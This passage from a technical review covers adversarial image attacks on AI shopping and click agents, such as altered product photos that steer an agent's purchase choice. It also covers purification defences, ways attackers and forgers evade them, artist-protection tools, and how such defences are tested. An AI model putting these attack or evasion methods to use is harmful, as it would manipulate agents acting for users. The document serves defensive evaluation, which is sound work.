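5. After 2,500 rounds, keep the version of the photo that succeeds most often among products not used in the search.

Qwen3-VL chose the seller's product 19.5% of the time without an attack and 93.3% of the time with the altered photo. The average rate under attack, over four models and several kinds of instructions, was 83.7%. Seip and Hein needed the weights of the model or of a closely related one. The same photos worked almost as well on two models that other developers had adapted from Qwen3-VL, and less well on a third. Photos made using three open models together had almost no effect on two commercial models.

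### JPEG against attackers who don't expect it

Compressing the page with JPEG at quality 75 lowered the PRAC attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, according to figures that *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* cites. Since the agent chose the product about one time in five even without the attack, compression removed nearly all of the attack's effect. But when the attacker accounted for JPEG compression while optimising the photo, the success rate rose to 53.3%. Seip and Hein conclude that it is unclear whether such pre-processing is a practical defence.

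*MissClick* reports similar drops but doesn't include the second test. The attack targets models that write the screen coordinates of a click digit by digit. A wrong hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as a wrong ones digit, so when the attacker wants a click in a specific place, the attack gives the hundreds digit 100 times the weight of the ones digit. The attacker may change the whole screenshot by up to 16/255, which a seller with one photo couldn't do. The table gives results for two models, OS-Atlas and UGround. The attack columns count only tasks the model had solved on the original screenshot.

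| Model and pre-processing | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Attack causes a wrong click | Attack causes the click it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG at quality 75 | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, Gaussian blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG at quality 75 | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
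| UGround, Gaussian blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Some of the remaining wrong clicks may not be due to the attack, because JPEG alone made OS-Atlas fail on at least 5.9% of the tasks it had previously solved. But the paper acknowledges that the low figures hold only for an attacker who is unaware of the pre-processing. PRAC, for example, recovered from 21.6% to 53.3% when the attacker took JPEG into account.

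### Why an attack loses force at an unexpected JPEG quality

An attacker who doesn't know the agent's JPEG quality setting can still prepare for the compression by using EOT over many random qualities. This works best when the agent's setting is within the range tried.

The reason is JPEG's rounding of wave strengths, described earlier. Let Q be the rounding step and r the distance from the clean strength to the nearest multiple of Q. A change d in the strength can survive only if

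|d| ≥ Q/2 − r

Suppose the clean strength is 45 and the attack lowers it by 6, to 39. With a step of 16, the clean value rounds to 48 and the attacked one to 32, so the change grows from 6 to 16. With a step of 50, both values round to 50 and the change disappears. In common JPEG software, the steps are about three times as large at quality 20 as at quality 60. An attacker who has tried only qualities of 60 and above has no reason to make changes large enough to survive quality 20.

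*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* measured the effect on 126 TextVQA images at 8/255. Against a set of attacks that included one hardened on JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, the agent's accuracy rose with stronger compression, from 60.1% at quality 30 to 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10. These results overstated the protection at quality 20, where accuracy fell to 57.1% when the study added an attack hardened on qualities from 10 to 95. At quality 50, close to the original range, the extra attack changed accuracy by only 0.8 points.

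Rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect. The study used the inequality to predict how many of an attack's changes JPEG would erase. The correlation between this prediction and the agent's accuracy was 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shop pages.

### The cost of purification when the agent has to read

Diffusion models work at a fixed picture size, often 256 by 256 pixels, and many purifiers shrink their input to fit. If a photograph is 1,024 pixels wide, letters 12 pixels tall become 3 pixels tall, and no denoiser can reliably restore them. A purifier can instead cut the picture into overlapping 256-by-256 tiles, purify each tile, and blend them together.

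*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compared the two approaches using Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a purifier that adds more noise to the regions that attract the model's attention and less to the rest. DC normally takes 200 denoising steps, while a faster version, DC-4, takes four. The table gives the drop in performance on clean inputs in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Purifier | TextVQA, 250 questions | Web shop, 200 pages |
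|---|---|---|
| DC-4, picture shrunk to 256 by 256 | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) |
| DC-4, full resolution | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) |
| DC with 200 steps, full resolution | 11.4 (7.7 to 15.3) | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) |

The 200-step version seems worse than DC-4 on TextVQA only because the two were scored differently. Its score is the average accuracy of four separate draws, whereas DC-4's answer is the most common one in 20 draws. When the study scored DC-4 by the average of four draws as well, DC-4 lost 10.8 points of accuracy on clean images. A vote over 20 draws therefore recovers more than half of the accuracy that a single purification loses. At 1.41 seconds per draw, the vote takes about 28 seconds per photograph on a fast graphics processor.

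The readout can't explain the damage from shrinking, because the version with shrinking also used a vote over eight draws. The result held on 1,000 further questions, where shrinking lowered the score by 41.5 points and DC-4 at full resolution lowered it by 5.9.

Earlier work on vision-language models had already found a high cost on text. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested DiffPure with LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and its TextVQA accuracy on clean images fell from 37.1% to 20.9%. Their own purifier, DiffCAP, tries to add no more noise than necessary:

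1. Add a little noise to the picture.
2. Run the model's image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and compare the list with the one from the previous round.
3. If the similarity is below 0.96, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, remove the noise with a diffusion model.

DiffCAP is based on the idea that the encoder's output stabilizes once noise has drowned out the perturbation. It reduced accuracy less than DiffPure did, but still lowered LLaVA's score on clean images to 28.3%. In AgenticPure's tests at full resolution, with a vote over eight draws, DiffCAP did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean TextVQA images. The two studies used different models, so resolution and voting may not explain the whole difference.

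Fu and colleagues also show why a purifier that works for a classifier can fail for a model that writes text. CLIPure cleans only a single vector that summarizes the picture, which is enough for a classifier that uses only that vector. In one such test, accuracy with CLIPure stayed above 80% at 4/255. LLaVA also uses vectors for individual parts of the picture, which CLIPure doesn't clean. With CLIPure, LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy was 36.1% on clean images and 1.4% under attack.

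### Robustness at equal clean cost

A denoiser can often gain robustness by destroying more of the picture, so a comparison is fair only if both sides lose about the same amount of clean accuracy. For each purifier, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* chose settings for three simple denoisers that brought their loss of clean accuracy as close as possible to the purifier's without exceeding it. DC-4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points on the shop pages, and the paper compared it with JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits, and random noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness steps.

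The unaware attacker in this test may change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Such changes are visible, but in a check, two people recognised the products in altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones. The limit also fits the earlier argument by Gilmer and colleagues that few real attackers need invisible changes. The study built eight perturbations for each page, three of them hardened against compression, rescaling, noise and blur. It scored each defence on the perturbation that harmed it most.

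Without a defence, at least one perturbation made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28.3%. DC-4 raised accuracy to 87.5%, compared with 40.0% for JPEG compression, 36.7% for rounding and 30.0% for noise. The advantage held on 273 other pages, where accuracy was 83.2% with DC-4 and 44.0% with the best simple denoiser. Even JPEG compression at quality 10, which lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points, reached only 68.3% on the original 60 pages.

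The protection depends greatly on the size and type of the perturbation. On the same shop pages, accuracy with JPEG or blur was at least 95.0% against PRAC's attack at 8/255, but 28.3% to 31.7% against the hardened perturbations at 64/255.

DC-4's robustness seems to come from the overall amount of noise rather than from the attention mask, which is meant to find the attacked region. Removing the mask changed robust accuracy by 3.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 9.2. This may be because the mask covers 15% of the page while the five photos fill about 30%, so a large part of an attacked photo may receive the lower noise level anyway.

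Adjusting the noise to each picture worked worse than using a fixed level. SSNI, a purifier that estimates the right level from the picture, kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed level that lowered accuracy on clean pictures by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose when a picture contained a smooth perturbation, which it scored much like ordinary content. DiffCAP kept only 30.0%, little more than an undefended agent.

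### When the attacker knows the purifier

AgenticPure's adaptive attacker optimises the photo through the defence for 60 rounds, on the exact page the agent will see. Of the defences tested, only JPEG requires BPDA. In the table, DC-4+ is a version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the attention mask. The intervals are again 95%.

| Defence | Clean cost | Pages attacked | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
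|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Noise, 16 brightness steps | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

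JPEG lost most of its apparent protection when the attacker knew about the defence. DC-4 lost 30 points but remained far ahead of JPEG, with the same loss of clean accuracy. DC-4 and DC-4+ are almost equal under the unaware attack but 23 points apart under the adaptive one, so a tester who used only unaware attacks would have seen little reason to choose the stronger setting. DC-4+ loses about 2 more points of clean accuracy than DC-4, although 200 pages are too few to measure that difference precisely.

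The accuracy figures for the adaptive attacks are upper bounds, because a better search might find perturbations that this one missed. The search is particularly hard because each gradient passes through the denoiser on every tile that covers the photo, and the noise changes in every round. To check for missed perturbations, the study tripled the number of rounds and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC-4 and by 15 points for a purifier with a fixed noise level.

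That check is less reassuring for DC-4 than it looks, because the 20 pages may not be representative. DC-4's accuracy on them was 97.5% before the extra rounds, compared with 57.5% on all 60. The study didn't run the check on DC-4+, whose 80.8% is the most impressive figure in the table. However, a real seller can't know exactly which page the agent will see, so would probably do worse than an attacker who does.

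Fu and colleagues had also tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew about it and reported strong resilience, but they used BPDA with the identity stand-in, which is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. With DiffCAP in place, LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy was 22.7% under an attack that ignored the purifier and 21.7% under their strongest adaptive attack. An attacker who gains only one point from knowing the whole defence is probably using poor gradients. AgenticPure's lower figures for DiffCAP come from a much larger budget and a different task, so they don't measure how far off the original result was.

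### From one decision to a whole task

All these tests score a single answer or click, but buying a product may take an agent dozens of steps. The AgenticPure tests give the agent one page. Seip and Hein come closer to real use by keeping earlier screenshots and actions in the model's input, but they replay a prepared route to the shop page and score only the choice of product.

When Seip and Hein built the altered photos without that history, the attack's success rate in the full setting fell from 98.6% to 80.7% on a sample of 12 products. With instructions that ask the model for an action without any reasoning, the rate fell from 86.0% to 60.0%. A purifier would alter every screenshot in the history as well as the current one, and none of these studies measured how that changes the agent's decisions.

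Small losses of accuracy on clean inputs could add up over many steps. If purification caused an error in 3% of steps, and the errors were independent, an agent would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. The real loss might be smaller, because an agent that notices a mistake can go back. Repetition can also help the attacker, as it does with repeated uploads to the panda service, because a randomised purifier makes a new random draw each time the agent looks at the page, which gives the attack another chance to work.

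Diffusion purifiers also delay every step an agent takes, which is why Seip and Hein rejected them for such agents. DC-4 needs about one second per draw on a shop page and combines four draws, so it would add more than a minute to a task in which the agent takes 20 steps. The version with 200 diffusion steps would add about an hour.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on what happens next. A click on an empty part of the page does no harm, but a click on the checkout button may complete a purchase. An agent that opens the wrong product might notice the mistake when it reads the description, or it might see the attacker's photo again at a larger size. A success rate for single clicks doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

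## What if the perturbation is the defence and the denoiser is the attack?

Artists and photographers can also use adversarial perturbations to defend themselves. Anyone with a few pictures by one artist can fine-tune an image generator, which means training it a little further, until it produces new pictures in that artist's style. A protective perturbation is a small change that the artist adds to a picture before publishing it, so that a generator trained on the picture learns badly. A forger can use a denoiser to remove this protection before training. Because the forger acts after the picture is published, they may also have tools that didn't exist when the artist published it.

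### How the protection works

Most of these perturbations target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, a network learns to remove noise from such lists, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Two popular protection tools, Glaze and Mist, attack the encoder with changes that people can barely see but that make the picture's compressed version match a different style.

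Anti-DreamBooth attacks the noise-removing network instead. Its inventors wanted to stop people from making fake portraits with DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning a generator on a few photographs of one person. With θ for the generator's weights, L for its training loss and η for the budget, the ideal perturbation δ solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η of ( min over θ of L(x + δ; θ) )

Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, so the defender needs a perturbation that keeps the loss high even after training. Anti-DreamBooth approximates this by repeating three steps:

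1. Fine-tune a copy of the generator on clean photographs of the person.
2. Use PGD to change the photographs that need protection, so that the copy's loss on them rises.
3. Fine-tune the original generator on the changed photographs, and use it for the next round.

A small perturbation budget is more realistic here than in most threat models. Gilmer and colleagues found few attackers who need to hide their changes, but artists need to hide theirs because visible noise spoils the work.

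### The denoiser changes sides

| | Image classifier | Published picture |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the perturbation | Attacker | Artist |
| Who runs the denoiser | Operator of the service | Forger |
| Who moves last | Attacker | Forger |
| Effect of leaving the denoiser out of a test | May understate resistance to unaware attackers | Overstates the protection |

A test that skips the service's denoiser may make an attack on a classifier look more dangerous than it is, which may make an operator too cautious. If a tester trains a generator directly on protected pictures, the protection looks stronger than it will be against a forger who denoises them first. This may persuade an artist to publish work that they would otherwise have kept offline.

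*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out another difference. If an attack built for one classifier doesn't transfer to another, it just fails there. But if a protective perturbation doesn't transfer to the model the forger uses as a purifier, that model can rebuild the picture without the perturbation. The forger can then use the cleaned picture with any generator, including the one the perturbation was built to disrupt.

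The order of moves matters because the artist can't recall a published picture. Let 𝒫 be the set of purifiers available to the forger, including the option of using none, and let V be the damage that the perturbation still does to the forger's results. The forger picks the purifier that leaves the least damage, so the picture's protection is

min over P in 𝒫 of V(P(x + δ))

Every new purifier enlarges 𝒫, so this minimum can fall over time but never rise. The operator of a classifier can respond to a new attack by changing the system, and the new version then handles the next upload. An artist can protect the next picture better, but the old one may remain in archives and in forgers' collections.

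### The test of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three tools on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They treated 18 protected pictures by each artist with mostly off-the-shelf image-processing methods, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the treated pictures. Crowd workers compared the generator's output with that of a generator trained on the unprotected originals, judging quality and style separately, with five people for each pair of pictures. People should prefer the forger's picture about 50% of the time if a treatment removed all of the protection, and close to 0% of the time if the protection held.

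With the most effective treatment, which combines added noise with a diffusion model, the median across artists was above 40% for every tool. The results were similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the treatment doesn't depend on the generator having already been trained on an artist's work. But a result just above 40% means people still preferred the pictures from generators trained on unprotected art somewhat more often, so the tools may have kept a little of their effect.

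When Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four treatments for each picture, the forger's results matched or beat those from unprotected art. This comparison favours the forger, because the best of four equally good pictures would beat a fifth one about 80% of the time. But a real forger can choose in the same way.

Glaze often failed even when no one tried to remove it. When Hönig and colleagues used an ordinary public training script, people preferred the pictures from models trained on Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The script differed from the one in the original evaluation mainly in the software library, the model and the settings, none of which an artist can control. Mist's developers had tested their tool against DiffPure, but with an outdated, low-resolution diffusion model. DiffPure worked significantly better with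 a newer one.

The study covers only ten artists, and with 50 judgements per artist on each question, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points. The judges weren't artists, because most artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that exposes weaknesses in these tools. The protection also varied greatly between artists, and the tools give them no way to check how vulnerable their own work is.

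### The reply from Glaze

The developers of Glaze tried the attack and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. On technical grounds, they objected mainly that it replaces many of the artist's pixels with pixels generated by a diffusion model, and so removes details of the style along with the protection. They found that quality suffered most in faces, textured art and high-contrast art, and that smooth, flat-coloured styles were more vulnerable to forgery. They later added that Hönig and colleagues' own code produced better pictures than the Glaze developers' reimplementation had.

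They also released version 2.1, which Glaze's account of the project still gives as its response. They say it is more resistant to this attack, but that no single test can capture its full effect. Hönig and colleagues reply that pictures published with earlier versions remain vulnerable, and that future attacks could adapt to the new version. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (June 2025) reported that another group had found critical weaknesses in Glaze and NightShade. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), NightShade goes further than Glaze by teaching a model to associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts.

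The two sides also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth using. Glaze's developers compare it to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They expect artists to update the tool and "re-glaze" their pictures as attacks improve. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise have held back.

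Both can be right, depending on the artist. Someone who has to show work online to find customers loses some image quality by using Glaze but may stop less determined forgers, while someone who publishes only because of Glaze takes on a new risk. The comparison with virus scanners is also imperfect. An updated scanner protects the same computer from then on, but re-glazing a picture doesn't help against a forger who has an older copy. An artist with 18 poorly protected pictures online has already published as many as Hönig and colleagues used.

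### Perturbations designed to survive purification

Purification also weakens the protection of faces. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, trained DreamBooth on protected photographs and used a face-recognition network to measure how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. Lower similarity means better protection, and the similarity without protection was 0.69. GrIDPure is a variant of DiffPure that repeatedly applies light purification to overlapping tiles.

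| Protection | No purification | Simple filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The table covers one person and 30 generated pictures per test, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Purification hardly changes HF-ADB's score, but only because HF-ADB gave almost no protection to begin with. A tester needs the first column as well as the others to see this.

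An artist who expects purification could build the perturbation through the purifier, just as an adaptive attacker builds one through a denoiser. The objective then becomes

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η of ( min over θ of L(Pure(x + δ); θ) )

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) judged that this took too much memory, because backpropagation through only five denoising steps needed up to 25 gigabytes. Their method, AntiPure, tries to make the purifier itself produce a flawed picture, so that the generator learns the flaws even if it trains normally. Each round works as follows.

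1. Add a little noise to the picture, as the purifier would.
2. Let the purifier's network estimate the noise, and compute the clean picture that this estimate implies.
3. Compute a score that rises if the noise estimate is wrong, if the implied picture contains more fine detail, and if the network gives a similar estimate when told that the noise level is much higher.
4. Take a PGD step that raises the score, within a budget of 8 brightness steps.

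AntiPure targets fine detail because a purifier adds too little noise to change the large shapes in a picture. The last part of the score makes it harder for the network to match its denoising to the actual noise level.

Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on two sets of photographs, each showing 50 people. After purification with GrIDPure, the similarity to the real person was 0.61 on the first set and 0.55 on the second, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for the best of four older methods. Unprotected photographs from the first set scored 0.69, but Yang and colleagues didn't purify those, so purification itself may account for part of the difference. They accept that AntiPure may not hide a person's identity. They argue instead that it leaves visible flaws that let people recognise a fake, but they support this with example pictures rather than a user study.

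AntiPure's advantage also depends on how long the forger purifies. On the first set of photographs, Yang and colleagues measured these similarities:

| Purification rounds | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

AntiPure protects better as the number of rounds increases, which Yang and colleagues present as growing robustness. But a forger can stop after ten rounds. If the forger chooses the number of rounds that copies the face best, the similarity is almost the same with AntiPure (0.636) as with Anti-DreamBooth (0.647). AntiPure still has a clear lead on BRISQUE, an automatic measure of visible image quality, at every setting in the table.

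These results don't show how well AntiPure works against purifiers it wasn't designed for. All of them use GrIDPure, and AntiPure builds its perturbation with full access to the purifier's network. In the test that Yang and colleagues call black-box, they replace Stable Diffusion 2.1 with version 1.5 but keep the same purifier. They leave better transfer to unknown models for future work.

*BlurGuard* (2025), which protects pictures against AI editing, uses a test closer to the forger's position. It applies seven purification methods to each picture and counts only the result whose edit is closest to an edit of the original. It reports that its perturbation resists all seven, while older protections fail. Unlike AntiPure's perturbation, BlurGuard's contains little fine detail, so purifiers that mainly remove fine detail have less to remove. The worst result over seven purifiers is only an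 upper bound on the protection, because a forger may find another purifier that works better.

### Evaluations from 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They built every perturbation against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255, then compared edits of the protected pictures with edits of the originals. The table shows the similarity between the two sets of edits, in decibels, for four of the protections. Higher values mean weaker protection, and an increase of 3 decibels halves the mean squared difference. EditorClean, their own purifier, uses a different type of network from the one the perturbations target.

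| Protection | No purification | IMPRESS | JPEG | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.74 | 16.94 | 16.47 | 19.35 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.94 | 18.35 | 16.58 | 19.32 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.10 | 16.32 | 16.08 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.33 | 16.39 | 16.11 | 17.52 |

AdvPaint, Mist and PhotoGuard do not survive ordinary JPEG compression, though a tester who tried only IMPRESS, a purifier made for this purpose, would conclude that they survive purification. EditorClean weakens all four protections further, but Zhao and colleagues' claim that it largely erases them is stronger than these figures support, since unprotected pictures scored 22.23 after JPEG compression, well above any value in the table. However, a forger needs only a convincing edit, which need not match the one that the original picture would have given.

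A forger may not need a specialised purifier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, found that general-purpose image models could weaken or remove six kinds of protection. In one test, they trained a generator on Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh and had another model name the style of its pictures. Van Gogh was among the top three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures without denoising, 48.2% with a specialised removal method and 74.6% with a general-purpose model. Even with the general-purpose model, he was the first guess for only 4.1%, so the size of the effect depends on the measure.

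Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protection that would survive the denoiser. They took 17 face photographs whose protection they had already removed, built new perturbations over several rounds, and ran the denoiser after each round. The new protection survived denoising on only 17% of the photographs, or about three. The search stopped improving after four rounds, so a better method might protect more of them. As with attacks on classifiers, a failed search doesn't prove that no perturbation would work.

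Tests of voice protection have the same weakness. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a perturbation against voice cloning that still works over 90% of the time after each of four standard audio operations, such as frequency filtering. These operations come from the evaluation of AntiFake, an older tool. But *TTS-Guard* (2026) reports that AntiFake's protection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.41 against a 2025 purifier designed to remove it.

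TTS-Guard avoids this problem by changing the order of moves. It checks whether a speech service is using a stolen model, so the model's owner sends the perturbed recordings to the service as queries instead of publishing them. The service has to purify them on arrival, which also lowers the quality of the cloned voices it sells. With the same purifier, TTS-Guard's success rate was still 0.83.

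## How should a defence with pre-processing be tested and reported?

AntiFake's protection looked weaker once someone tried a purifier that its original tests had left out. Tests of denoisers often go wrong in the same way, because the attack omits something that a real opponent could do and the defence then looks stronger than it is. No procedure can rule this out, but these five steps make the error less likely and easier for others to find.

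1. Write down the threat model, including where in the pipeline the attacker can make changes and where the budget applies.
2. Freeze the pipeline. Put every step from the uploaded file to the decision into one program, including the resizing method, the number of draws and the readout.
3. Attack that program as a whole. Use exact gradients where they exist, BPDA only for steps that have no usable gradient, and EOT for randomness. Then try other kinds of attack and keep the most harmful result for each image.
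4. Save the altered pictures as ordinary files, check that they are within the budget, and run the frozen program on them with new random numbers.
5. Report robust accuracy beside clean accuracy with and without the defence, using the same images and the same readout.

Defenders should state the threat model before testing, because if they write it after seeing the results, they can exclude the attacks that worked. Under the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. If a defence claims to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack under a different limit may be useful to know about, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

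The history of SABRE, a defence that filters and rebuilds each picture, shows why the pipeline has to stay fixed. After a leading security conference had accepted SABRE, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reported a bug in its evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's developers then changed the defence three times, and Carlini defeated each new version with a similarly small edit. A score therefore applies only to the version of the code that was tested, and the developers should publish that version together with the trained model. Otherwise, other researchers have to rebuild the defence before they can test it. For their 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them.

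If the pipeline is random, a weak version of an image may succeed once by chance and be kept as the most harmful result. The tester should use one set of random draws to choose the most harmful version of each image and a new set to score it.

If a defence can refuse to answer, the results in step 5 should also include how many clean images it refuses. Comparisons with older defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for them, even if the original papers reported higher accuracy.

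### Worst-case claims and claims about one deployment

The purpose of a test affects steps 1 and 3. The 2019 guidelines contrast testing a spam detector whose attackers can't access the model with testing the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. A worst-case claim assumes an attacker who knows everything except future random numbers and has as much computing time as the search needs. Such a claim can be useful even if nobody wants to attack the system, because an attack searches for rare failures that random tests would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, for example, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

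The threat model can be narrower when the claim is about a particular deployment. The attacker may have to start from a file, make changes that still work after the service's real resizing, and stay within a query limit. Steps 2, 4 and 5 still apply, but the program in step 2 must now match the real service exactly.

It is more controversial to assume that the attacker is also unaware of the denoiser. The 2019 guidelines reject this assumption whatever the purpose of the test. Their position is hard to dispute for a service that anyone can query, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed only about 50 queries to identify a common resizing setting. But sometimes the person who made the perturbation can no longer adapt it. For example, someone who altered photographs to defeat one face-recognition system can't revise the copies that another company has already collected. To measure how well its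 own pre-processing works on those copies, that company can test it with attacks made by someone who doesn't know about it.

A tester who assumes the attacker is unaware of the pre-processing should explain why the attacker can't learn about it or respond to it, and how long that will remain true. Reporting an adaptive result next to the unaware one also helps. With both results for the purifier DC-4, a shop operator would see that 30 points of accuracy depended on attackers not knowing about the purifier.

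### Checks that reveal a failed attack

High accuracy under attack can mean that the defence works or that the attack doesn't. Several comparisons help to tell these apart, and the table gives examples from two studies. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa built a denoiser that makes attacks fail in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024).

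| Change to the test | Result if the attack works | Example of a failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the budget | Accuracy approaches zero | An ensemble of yes-or-no classifiers had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at half the pixel range |
| Run more rounds | Accuracy hardly falls | Another ensemble kept 48% after 10 rounds, but 10% after 250 rounds with larger steps |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack leaves lower accuracy | A classifier with a denoiser kept 88% under PGD and 1% under a random search |
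| Compare exact and approximate gradients | Exact gradients leave lower accuracy | The same system kept 88% with exact gradients and 0% with BPDA |
| Compare aware and unaware attackers | The aware attacker leaves much lower accuracy | A defence that mixes each upload with other pictures kept about 57% and 63.4% |

The 40% in the first row can't be the true robust accuracy, because that budget is large enough for an attacker to turn every picture the same grey. With ten equally common classes, no pipeline can correctly label more than about 10% of identical grey squares.

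The 2019 guidelines suggest doubling the number of rounds and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. White-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but some defences have needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one reveals a fault in the white-box test, because the white-box attacker could have used the same method. There is not necessarily a fault when an approximate gradient works better than the exact one, since an exact gradient can be useless if the classifier's output jumps with every small change to the picture. For one defence of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture and reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. If an approximation does better than the exact gradient,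 the tester should look for a still better approximation.

The last row led to a similar discovery. The original test of the mixing defence averaged several perturbations that had been built separately. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients in every round, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The classifier had kept 42.5% without the mixing, so the defence added almost no robustness.

If a defence is randomised, the tester can also fix the random numbers, give them to the attacker and repeat the attack. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, probably an error in the attack code. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch accuracy rise.

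These checks can expose a bad attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is good. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) calls an earlier set of indicators passive, because they only hint at a failed evaluation. A more active check is to run the attack on a system that should fail, such as a defence that others have already defeated or the same pipeline with its protective part switched off. If the attack can't defeat those systems, its failure against the real defence isn't evidence of robustness. The 2019 guidelines also warn against following their own checklist mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every item, while Mądry and colleagues' model fails at least one despite being robust.

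### How ME-Net passed its own adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, almost all with claimed adaptive tests, and defeated them all using only known techniques. The developers of twelve confirmed the results.

One of the thirteen, ME-Net, is a denoiser. It deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which treats the picture as a table of numbers and fits a simple pattern to the remaining entries. The classifier trains on many pictures rebuilt this way.

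ME-Net's developers attacked it with PGD and BPDA, using the identity function as a stand-in for all the pre-processing, and repeated the attack from several random starting points. They also designed two attacks for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the rebuilt picture and added it to the original. The other limited the gradient to the picture's large-scale structure. Both did much worse than PGD with BPDA, which should have been a warning, because an attack designed for a defence ought to beat a general one.

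The tests did not use EOT. Each round followed the gradient for one random set of missing pixels, and the next round faced a different set. Extra starting points don't help, because the gradients are just as noisy on every attempt. Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT by averaging the gradient over 40 sets of missing pixels in each of 200 rounds, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under BPDA and EOT |
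|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

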